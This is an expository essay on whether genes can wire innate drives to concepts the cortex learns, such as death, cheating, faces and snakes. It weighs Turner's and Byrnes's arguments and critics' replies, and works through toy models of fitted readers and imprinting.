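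Turner uses "detector" to mean a circuit that is active when someone thinks about death and inactive when they don't. He accepts that genes help to build every concept indirectly, as a developer shapes a neural network's concepts by choosing its design and data. He also makes an exception for sensory signals that arrive at a fixed place, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the output cells of the retina. But he infers that genes can't directly build a detector for thoughts about your family, for the suspicion that someone is scamming you, or for the belief that another person has higher status than you.

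Turner presents the implications for AI as a three-way choice. At least one of these must be true:

- Genes solved the problem, and AI developers could solve it too.
- Genes solved the problem in a way that AI developers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly address the vast majority of interesting concepts.

He defends the last option. Its wording leaves room for a few exceptions, although the essay's title does not.

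Turner originally gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he gave 8 per cent to a slightly different claim, that genes access several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of arguments from the 1950s by the psychologist Daniel Lehrman. Lehrman objected to calling a chick's pecking innate, because it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. This is a good reason to ask how a behaviour develops, but a weak reason to lower the estimate, because if nearly every chick makes those movements, natural selection can build on the result whether or not we call it innate.

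In October 2024, Turner raised his estimate to 30 per cent because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks so that chosen data change only chosen parts of the network. If genes steer learning in a similar way, which he says is unclear, a concept could end up in a roughly predictable part of the cortex. Something like this seems to happen at least for faces, because input from central vision and existing connections help to determine where the face region forms.

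### Byrnes's version

Byrnes reaches the same difficulty from the opposite direction. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he starts with an innate drive he is confident exists, the drive to feel liked and admired, and asks how it could work.

Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking the drive to be admired is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gains them nothing. He would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could help him more. The drive also varies between people, as sensitivity to pain does, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. He would expect a useful learned habit, such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails, to vary much less. These reasons are suggestive, but learned tastes can also vary a lot, and someone might have learned that the approval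 of famous people is usually worth having.

Byrnes argues that if the drive is innate, its circuit must be in the hypothalamus or brainstem, while the understanding of what Rita just implied is in the cortex. He describes the cortex's model of the world as a huge unlabeled data structure, and he calls connecting its contents to the right instincts a symbol grounding problem. He admits that one could respond by rejecting his assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, but he doesn't think that's right.

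Turner and Byrnes agree that genes can't simply wire a drive to the neurons for a concept. Turner takes this as evidence that genes hardcode relatively simple machinery, such as reward circuits and settings for learning, and that human values develop from it. Byrnes still believes in a specific innate circuit for a specific social drive, so he concludes that evolution must have found some way to connect it to the concept.

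They also differ about location. Turner writes that even the broad area for language varies from person to person. Byrnes has granted that most people probably store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre or so, and that only the individual neurons are unpredictable. A millimetre seems optimistic, since the position of the face region varies by about a centimetre. (Byrnes doubts that the fear of death is innate in any case.)

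### How the premises hold up

There is good evidence that people learn most of the concepts in question. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to a researcher whom the patient had met only a day or two earlier. The evidence is less clear for faces, because babies aged two to nine months already have a brain region that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Turner notes that his conclusion could hold even if the cortex doesn't learn everything from scratch, as long as learning determines which neurons come to represent the concept.

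Whether a concept's location in the cortex is predictable depends on the scale. The whole region is often predictable, as the maps of face and place regions showed. Turner is right that the language area varies, but a circuit that reads from matching zones in both hemispheres would still reach the language area in most people.

Fine patterns are less predictable, especially for narrow distinctions such as those between animal species. Single cells seem unpredictable, though the evidence is indirect.

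The premise that a hardcoded detector needs a predictable address holds for a fixed reader, as the derivation for exchangeable cells showed. But a fitted reader, whose effects and teaching signal depend on genes, could also be called "hardcoded", and it doesn't need the address in advance.

A critical review posted under Turner's essay makes a related objection. Animals had circuits for controlling the body long before they had a cortex. The reviewer argues that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts are tied to those older circuits from the start. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the body's fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The example doesn't provide any, because the thought would have the same effect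 on someone who had simply learned to fear weapons.

The table applies these findings to particular concepts. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections, since nobody has built or found such a reader.

| Concept | What is predictable before learning | What a fixed reader could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A face | The rough position of a region | Detect faces in most people, with some false alarms for bodies |
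| A place | The rough position of a region, more consistently than for faces | Detect scenes in most people, with fewer false alarms |
| An animal | That cells in the right amygdala will respond to animals more often than to other things | Give a weak signal for animals in general |
| A particular person | Only what applies to people in general | Detect a person, but not which one |
| Death | No known region or characteristic sensory input | Nothing specific |
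| Being cheated | No known region or characteristic sensory input | Nothing specific |

Faces and places come closest to passing, at least when someone is looking at them rather than just thinking of them.

The conclusions about death and cheating are less certain because the mapping studies did not test those concepts. Huth's map of objects and actions had a common layout across people, so the concept of cheating might fall in a predictable region among other social actions. But a circuit connected to that region would presumably also respond to gossip and gifts.

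### Relative positions and people born blind

Turner himself raises the objection that concepts might settle in reliable positions relative to each other. Edge detectors form in the primary visual cortex, shape detectors form somewhere predictable beyond it, and the concept of a person might form in a predictable place beyond those. One reader of the essay went further and suggested that if genes encoded where sensations such as heat on the elbow register, and how far every other concept is from these, they could locate the other concepts too.

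This second proposal confuses the difference between activity patterns with physical distance in the cortex. People do share many of the relations between concepts, but those relations are between activity patterns. The pattern for "snake" can be very similar to the pattern for "rope" in everyone without "snake" being stored at any particular distance from the cells for touch. An axon can only follow physical directions, so these shared relations can't guide it to "snake".

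Turner replies that people born blind develop "dramatically different functional areas". A circuit wired to the place where sighted people store the concept of a person would therefore be wired to the wrong place in blind people. Yet blind people care about others, so Turner argues that the circuit either isn't an important cause of caring or doesn't exist, and he favours the latter.

Experiments with blind people don't support this as well as he suggests. Category responses in their visual cortex have much the same layout as in sighted people, so a circuit connected to the area that usually responds to faces would probably still receive some relevant signal, though a weaker one.

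The argument also assumes that anything important in sighted people must be necessary in everyone. A sighted child might come to care about people through their faces, voices and touch, and a blind child through voices and touch alone. The blind child would lack one of these causes without obviously caring less. Still, the example of blind people shows that a visual address can't be the whole explanation.

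The monkeys that grew up without seeing faces would be better evidence for Turner's argument, because their face patches were weak or missing. But a circuit that fails after such an unusual childhood could still have evolved.

### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that human values are heritable. He cites a heritability of about 40 per cent for political values, and a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins that found an average heritability of 49 per cent. He adds that the influence of genes often grows with age, as with intelligence, whose heritability rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few crude drives before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates.

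Miller's own examples show why heritability can't settle whether the genome can point to a learned concept. His list of heritable traits includes voter turnout and biases in how people invest, and he co-wrote a study of the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones. Evolution has had no time to wire a circuit to the concept of an election or a smartphone. Genes must affect these behaviours in some other way, perhaps by making people more sociable or more averse to risk. They could affect attitudes to much older things, such as family and death, in the same way.

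Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that he too would expect genes to explain about half of the variation in people's values. He said that the argument concerns only the mechanism.

Byrnes offers an explanation for the effect of age. Suppose someone has innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing. A sheltered child who has never heard those ideas can't adopt them, but an adult has probably come across them and adopted them. Genetic differences would therefore have more visible effects as people grow older. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of innate reward would favour authoritarianism, so the explanation is incomplete.

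Miller also thinks that Turner misunderstands evolution. Turner wrote that genes can't scan a brain to find the concept of death. Miller replies that they don't need to, because natural selection keeps the variants that build something useful. If genes did need to scan, he says, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina.

He is right that evolution can find wiring that works without any knowledge of why it works. But unlike a spine, an instinct wired to a learned concept has to connect to cells whose meaning depends on what the individual has learned. If the cells are exchangeable, a child who inherits the wiring doesn't inherit its usefulness, so there is no inherited benefit for selection to act on.

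### A coarse model that learning refines

Genes might provide a rough model of the world, with built-in states such as "another person is here". Learning would then add detail to these states without replacing them. A mathematical version of this idea came up in the discussion of Turner's essay, and a simplified form shows how it would work. Let z be a detailed state that someone has learned to recognise, such as "my sister is in the kitchen". A function f assigns it to a built-in state s, such as "another person is here":

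s = f(z)

The innate reward R depends only on the built-in state:

reward = R(f(z))

Genes can fix R before birth, because the list of built-in states never changes. The difficulty is now in f, which has to assign each newly learned state to the right built-in one. If genes reserved a group of cells for concepts of people, and all such concepts later formed there, being in that group would be enough for f to assign a concept correctly. If concepts of people could form anywhere, f would have to be learned, and the circuit would be a fitted reader.

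The brain does have some built-in structure of this kind. Newborn monkeys have a rough map of the visual field, and category regions later form within it. But the map's built-in states represent positions in space, not what is at those positions. A region that preferred faces at birth would fit the proposal much better. The early preference for faces in babies is some evidence that such a region exists, but the results from monkeys that never saw faces are evidence against it.

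Turner also allows that our ancestors may have had simpler models of the world, in which evolution could more easily have connected a circuit to "food", and that we may have inherited the connection. He doesn't consider this likely.

Even if the proposal is correct, it can't give an instinct access to fine detail. Every z that belongs to the same built-in state gets the same reward, so a circuit that responds to "another person is here" responds equally to a sister and a stranger.

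### Is "direct" the right test?

Another critic proposed ignoring the wiring and asking whether a gene could change one attitude without affecting others. If a gene's only visible effect were to change how its carriers thought about seeking power, genes would evidently have fine control over that attitude, even if the mechanism were indirect.

This is a sensible test of how precisely genes can influence values, but passing it wouldn't show that any innate circuit detects the concept. A hypothetical gene could alter one taste receptor and make only liquorice taste worse. Its carriers would dislike liquorice but otherwise be the same as everyone else. The gene would have changed a signal from the tongue, and no circuit would need to find the concept "liquorice" in the cortex.

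Few genes seem likely to pass the test because, as Miller himself notes, each trait depends on many genes and each gene affects many traits.

Another objection was that "directly specified" has no clear meaning. The suggested replacement was to compare how much a trait changes when the genome varies with how much it changes when the environment varies. That would be clearer, but like heritability, it measures the size of a genetic influence without showing how genes exert it. Pope replied to the critics that how genes exert their influence is what matters to him and Turner, who hope to use a similar mechanism to shape the values of AI systems.

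### Two claims of different strength

The title of Turner's essay suggests that genes can't point to any learned concept. The face region is a counterexample, or close to one. Much of its preference for faces may come from experience, but it forms in a predictable enough place for a genetically fixed connection to it to be useful in most people.

The evidence much better supports a weaker claim, that fixed wiring alone can't point to a fine-grained concept. Here, the distinction between two concepts is fine-grained if both activate the same mix of positions, cell types and connections, which are the only differences between cells that genes can use before learning. The derivation for exchangeable cells then applies, and a fixed reader does no better than chance at telling the two concepts apart.

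The weaker claim still allows genes to target a concept approximately, because a circuit could combine several coarse signals. Suppose that three fixed readers respond to "animal", "long and thin" and "on the ground". Each works in 80 per cent of people and also responds to 10 per cent of other things, and their errors are independent. A circuit that requires all three would detect snakes in 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of people, and would respond to only 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, of other things. It would still respond to eels and lizards, but that mistake does little harm.

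Nobody has shown that the cortex has three such signals in predictable places. Even a hundred would not distinguish a sister from other women who activated them all equally. It is hard to name even one such signal for being cheated.

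## How an innate signal can find a concept after it has been learned

A fitted reader, unlike a fixed one, doesn't have to be wired in advance to the place where the cortex will store a concept. A crude innate detector and adjustable connections may be enough to link an instinct to it, as in Marblestone's example, where the word "spider" comes to trigger a flinch.

A young animal has to learn from narrow signals like the one behind the flinch. According to Asterisk, survival and reproduction come far too late for it to learn from them, so evolution had to supply many signals that are more specific and that differ between species.

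### One rule in two brains

The simplest rule for fitting a reader is

change in weight = rate × (teaching signal − output) × input

The output is the sum of the weighted inputs, as before. The teaching signal is 1 when the innate detector fires and 0 when it doesn't, and the rate sets the size of each step. The rule strengthens the connections from active cells when the output is below the teaching signal and weakens them when it is above. Connections from inactive cells stay the same because their input is 0.

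Suppose the reader samples three groups of cortical cells. In Anna, the first group responds only to snakes and the second only to ropes. In Ben, it is the other way round. In both people, the third group responds to anything long and thin, including snakes and ropes. All the weights start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the detector fires for snakes because they slither.

| Encounter (illustration) | Teaching signal | Output in both people | Anna's weights afterwards | Ben's weights afterwards |
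|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Rope | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50, −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Snake | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63, −0.25, 0.38 | −0.25, 0.63, 0.38 |
| Rope | 0 | 0.13 | 0.63, −0.31, 0.31 | −0.31, 0.63, 0.31 |
| Snake | 1 | 0.94 | 0.66, −0.31, 0.34 | −0.31, 0.66, 0.34 |
| Rope | 0 | 0.03 | 0.66, −0.33, 0.33 | −0.33, 0.66, 0.33 |

After six encounters, both readers give 0.98 for a snake and 0 for a rope. Anna and Ben end up with different wiring, but their readers' outputs match at every step. Genes would only have to specify the rule, the detector and the region the reader samples. Mouse brains seem to contain circuits of this kind, since mice could learn either to approach or to flee when a laser activated an arbitrary set of piriform cells.

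A reader fitted to a detector's signal can become more reliable than the detector. Suppose the detector fires for 60 per cent of snakes, because the rest lie still, and for 5 per cent of ropes, because a few swing in the wind. With a low learning rate, the reader's output for each kind of object settles near the average teaching signal, which is 0.6 for snakes and 0.05 for ropes. A threshold of 0.3 then separates the two almost perfectly.

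Averaging can't remove a consistent mistake, though. If the detector always fires for eels, the reader will learn to respond to eels too, and to anything else that regularly accompanies the detector's response. If Anna meets snakes only in long grass, the cells for long grass gain as much weight as the cells for snakes, and they lose it only when she walks through long grass without meeting a snake.

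### Why a word can set off the response

When Anna sees a snake, cells for the concept and cells for its appearance are both active. Suppose one encounter raises the weight of each group from 0 to 0.5, so that the sight of a snake now gives an output of 1. The word "snake" activates the concept cells but not the appearance cells, so it gives an output of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, the word alone is enough to make her freeze.

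Then someone mentions snakes over dinner. The detector does not fire, so the teaching signal is 0 and the output of 0.5 is too high. The rule cuts the weight of the concept cells to 0.25, and the word no longer has any effect. If fears worked this way, a single calm conversation would remove a person's fear of the word.

Real fears are more persistent, so the brain probably doesn't treat every time the detector stays off as evidence that the response was wrong. But fears can fade. *Inner alignment in the brain* notes that after exposure therapy, someone may stay calm when imagining or even seeing a spider.

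*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* suggests how both could be true. In Byrnes's sketch of how young children come to fear strangers, innate detectors in the brainstem register an adult, and the default reaction is fear. But if the cortex predicts safety and comfort, the brainstem uses that prediction instead. If a stranger stays for a while and plays nicely, the child gradually relaxes, and the relaxed state becomes the new teaching signal. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and doesn't insist that it happens in people.

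The same principle would preserve Anna's fear at dinner. If the brainstem accepts the reader's output whenever its own detector gives no signal, the teaching signal equals the output and the weights don't change. To reduce the fear, exposure therapy would then need some other signal, such as the brainstem registering that the person has calmed down.

### How many encounters are enough?

A fear of snakes would be of little use if it took a hundred encounters with snakes to learn. A simple model shows how the number of teaching events a reader needs depends on the way the cortex arranges its activity patterns.

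Suppose the reader sets its weights to the average pattern from m encounters with snakes, measured relative to the average pattern for everything else. This is roughly what the rule above does in its first few steps. Two properties of the patterns matter:

- a is the squared distance between the average snake pattern and the average pattern for other things, divided by the total variance of the patterns around their average.
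- D is the number of independent ways in which the patterns vary, assuming that they vary equally in each.

If the threshold is halfway between the two averages and the variation follows a bell curve, the share of snakes that the reader misses is the part of a standard bell curve that lies more than z below its middle, where

z = a√D / (2√(a + (1 + a)/m))

The formula for false alarms is the same except that 1/m replaces (1 + a)/m. The table assumes a = 0.5 and D = 50.

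| Encounters with snakes (illustration) | Snakes missed | False alarms for unrelated things |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 7% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

One encounter is enough for a useful reader, and five give most of the benefit that any number of encounters could. This depends on a large D. The pattern from a single snake includes accidental features, such as the lighting that day, which are less likely to produce a misleading match if the variation is spread over many dimensions. With D = 10 and everything else the same, the reader would miss 29 per cent of snakes after one encounter and 19 per cent after five.

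At a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent, a person who knows 10,000 things would still freeze at 170 of them. Closely related things, such as ropes, would cause more errors than the model predicts. Further learning could correct these errors if the reader received a signal when it was wrong.

### Storing a few examples in the genome

A reader of Turner's essay suggested that genes might not need a live snake to provide the teaching signal. The genome could store a few examples of a concept, such as ten pictures of trees. Once the cortex had learned about the world, a circuit could search for the neurons that responded most strongly to those pictures. Instead of pictures, the genome could store other constraints, such as how the neurons' activity should change over time. The constraints would only have to favour the concept over the alternatives, not define it exactly.

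Ten greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, would take about 41,000 base pairs, or 0.0013 per cent of the human genome, so the genome again has room for them. The difficulty is using them to find the tree cells. A circuit would have to feed the stored pictures into the visual system as if the person were seeing them, and then detect which cortical cells responded. No known circuit does this for pictures of objects.

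A detector in the superior colliculus can do this more simply. Its wiring acts as a stored template, and the examples come from real objects. When an object matches the template, the cortex is already processing that object, so the cortical cells active at that moment are the ones to connect to the innate signal. In practice, specifying a concept by example may therefore amount to fitting a reader to cortical activity.

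The same reader of the essay extended the idea to death. The reader suggested that genes might identify it as something that follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to act. Turner replied that genes can't access many of these concepts either. His reply is persuasive for "unable to act" but less so for pain, which has its own nerves and could serve as a teaching signal.

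Another suggestion was that genes could point to "family" by making the brain store the face a child sees most in its early years, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. Turner agreed that genes could do this, but doubted that it would locate the concept of family in the child's model of the world. An adopted child would store the faces of its adoptive parents, which may be close enough to what actually happens in families.

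### Proxy matching and the gosling

Another participant in the discussion proposed a more general version called proxy matching. An older part of the brain contains a proxy, a simple innate circuit that roughly tracks what a circuit in the newer brain will learn to track. At some stage of development, the two are active together more than any other pair, and this correlation connects them. The learned circuit then gradually replaces the proxy. The proxy can be very crude because it only has to distinguish its target from the other candidates at that stage.

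Imprinting is the model for this proposal. In Byrnes's sketch of how goslings imprint, the crude detector is in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. It trains the reader only during a critical period between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then the reader's connections are frozen. Genes also give the reader mainly visual inputs and wire its output. Other innate circuits can use that output to reward the gosling for staying near its mother, and even for planning to.

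Fitting a reader solves the problem of the address because the reader's output always arrives in the same place, even though the location of the cells that represent the mother is unpredictable.

Turner accepted that imprinting works something like this, but replied that it relies on cues the senses can detect directly. A mother goose is large, nearby and moving, so imprinting never required genes to locate an abstract concept. He could not think of a proxy for "someone is cheating me" that would explain why people care so consistently about punishing cheats.

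Both sides have a point. The gosling learns to recognise one particular goose that its genes don't specify, so its response goes well beyond the original cue. But a gosling can't show whether the response attaches to a concept or only to an appearance, because we can't test how it reacts to being told that its mother is coming. People do react when told about snakes, which suggests that a response can spread from a sensory cue to a concept. Turner's challenge is harder to answer when there is no initial sensory cue.

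### What chicks do

Experiments on domestic chicks support the innate detector in Byrnes's sketch. Chicks that have never seen a hen tend to prefer a stuffed hen to an artificial object such as a coloured box, provided they have had some general stimulation. The head and neck matter most, and a stuffed hen with its parts jumbled attracts chicks about as well as a normal one if the head and neck are intact. The detector is therefore more selective than imprinting on boots and boxes suggests, though still too crude to identify a particular hen.

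The detector and the learned reader also seem to be separate. After damage to a small part of the forebrain, the intermediate medial mesopallium, chicks no longer recognise the object they imprinted on, but they still prefer hens to artificial objects.

The critical period fits less well. Chicks that have seen nothing suitable can imprint later than usual, so experience helps close the period. Some chicks also transfer their attachment to a second object, which would be impossible if the circuit were permanently frozen.

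The experiments don't show whether the detector sends a teaching signal. It might only make the chick look at the hen, and the chick might then become attached to whatever it sees most. Genes would still influence what the chick learns, but only by influencing what it looks at. Arcaro and colleagues explain the face patches of monkeys in a similar way.

Drift like that in the piriform cortex would also weaken a frozen reader. If 2 per cent of the cells that represent the mother were replaced each day, half of them would be gone after 34 days, which would halve the reader's output. The piriform code changes at least this fast, though the code for a mother's appearance may be more stable. A reader could also adjust to slow drift by using its own response as the teaching signal. As long as it still responds to the mother, it can strengthen connections from cells that have recently joined the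 pattern.

### Signals from the body

Signals from inside the body, as well as detectors for sights and sounds, could teach a reader when a concept matters. *Functions of Interoception* (Quigley, Kanoski and colleagues, 2021) reviews how the nervous system senses and anticipates these internal signals, which contribute to eating, memory and emotion.

The critical review under Turner's essay draws on a theory called active inference to argue that the cortex learns partly by predicting the body. In this theory, the brain uses past experience to anticipate its inputs instead of waiting for them (Barrett and Simmons, 2015). According to the reviewer, genes set a preferred value for a bodily variable, such as "not hungry", and older circuits already measure that variable. The cortex then learns what in the world changes it, so food comes to matter. No separate mechanism has to find the concept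 of food afterwards, because the cortex learned the concept partly to predict hunger.

As a learning rule, this is much the same as a fitted reader. The body's signal is the teaching signal, and the cortex's prediction is the output. The important difference is that hunger is a more informative teaching signal than a detector for dark blobs, because it already combines information about the stomach, the blood and the body's reserves.

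However, the body must react before the cortex can learn to predict its reaction. An empty stomach produces hunger even in someone who knows nothing about food, but being cheated speeds up the heart only in someone who already recognises the cheating or has lost something they expected. Turner made a similar point about love for one's family. He accepted that evolution could build on older bodily controls, but didn't see how those controls made that concept any easier to reach.

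### Insults, cheating and death

Byrnes proposes a teaching signal for social concepts that have no sensory cue. Suppose a readout has learned from painful experience to trigger a cringe when the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched" is active. The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" shares some of these cells, so it produces a weaker response. If the first pattern has ten equally weighted cells and the second includes three of them, the second response is 0.3 times as strong. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is quick and involuntary, and need not involve sympathy.

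The brainstem now receives a signal about someone else's feeling through a connection that genes have already wired. A second innate circuit could combine this signal with one's own state. In Byrnes's oversimplified example of envy, the circuit gives a negative reward if I am unhappy and the signal indicates that another person is happy. Such a circuit could also send a teaching signal to another reader, so evolution could build up social instincts in stages. Byrnes thinks the drive to be liked works through these simulations, which would explain why Rita's remark hurts even though its sound reveals nothing.

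The proposal doesn't fully explain how the brainstem would distinguish a weak signal about another person's pain from a mild expectation of one's own. Seeing or hearing the other person might help, but people also feel hurt when they remember an insult while alone. Byrnes admits to glossing over some problems, though he expects them to be solvable. His evidence is partly introspection and partly that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts.

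The brain might also learn to recognize cheating from a crude innate signal, such as one triggered by losing an expected reward while another person is present. This signal would be an imprecise proxy for cheating, which is consistent with people sometimes getting angry at objects, such as a vending machine that keeps their money. Nobody has shown that the brain learns about cheating this way.

Fear of death is harder to explain, because nobody can learn from their own death. But a person may fear death without having a reader for it. Someone who enjoys company and dreads pain can work out that dying is painful and would end that company. One participant in the discussion argued for this explanation because children often have to be told that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. He would expect an innate aversion to appear as soon as they grasped the concept. That is a reasonable objection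 to a fixed reader, but a fitted reader would also need time to learn.
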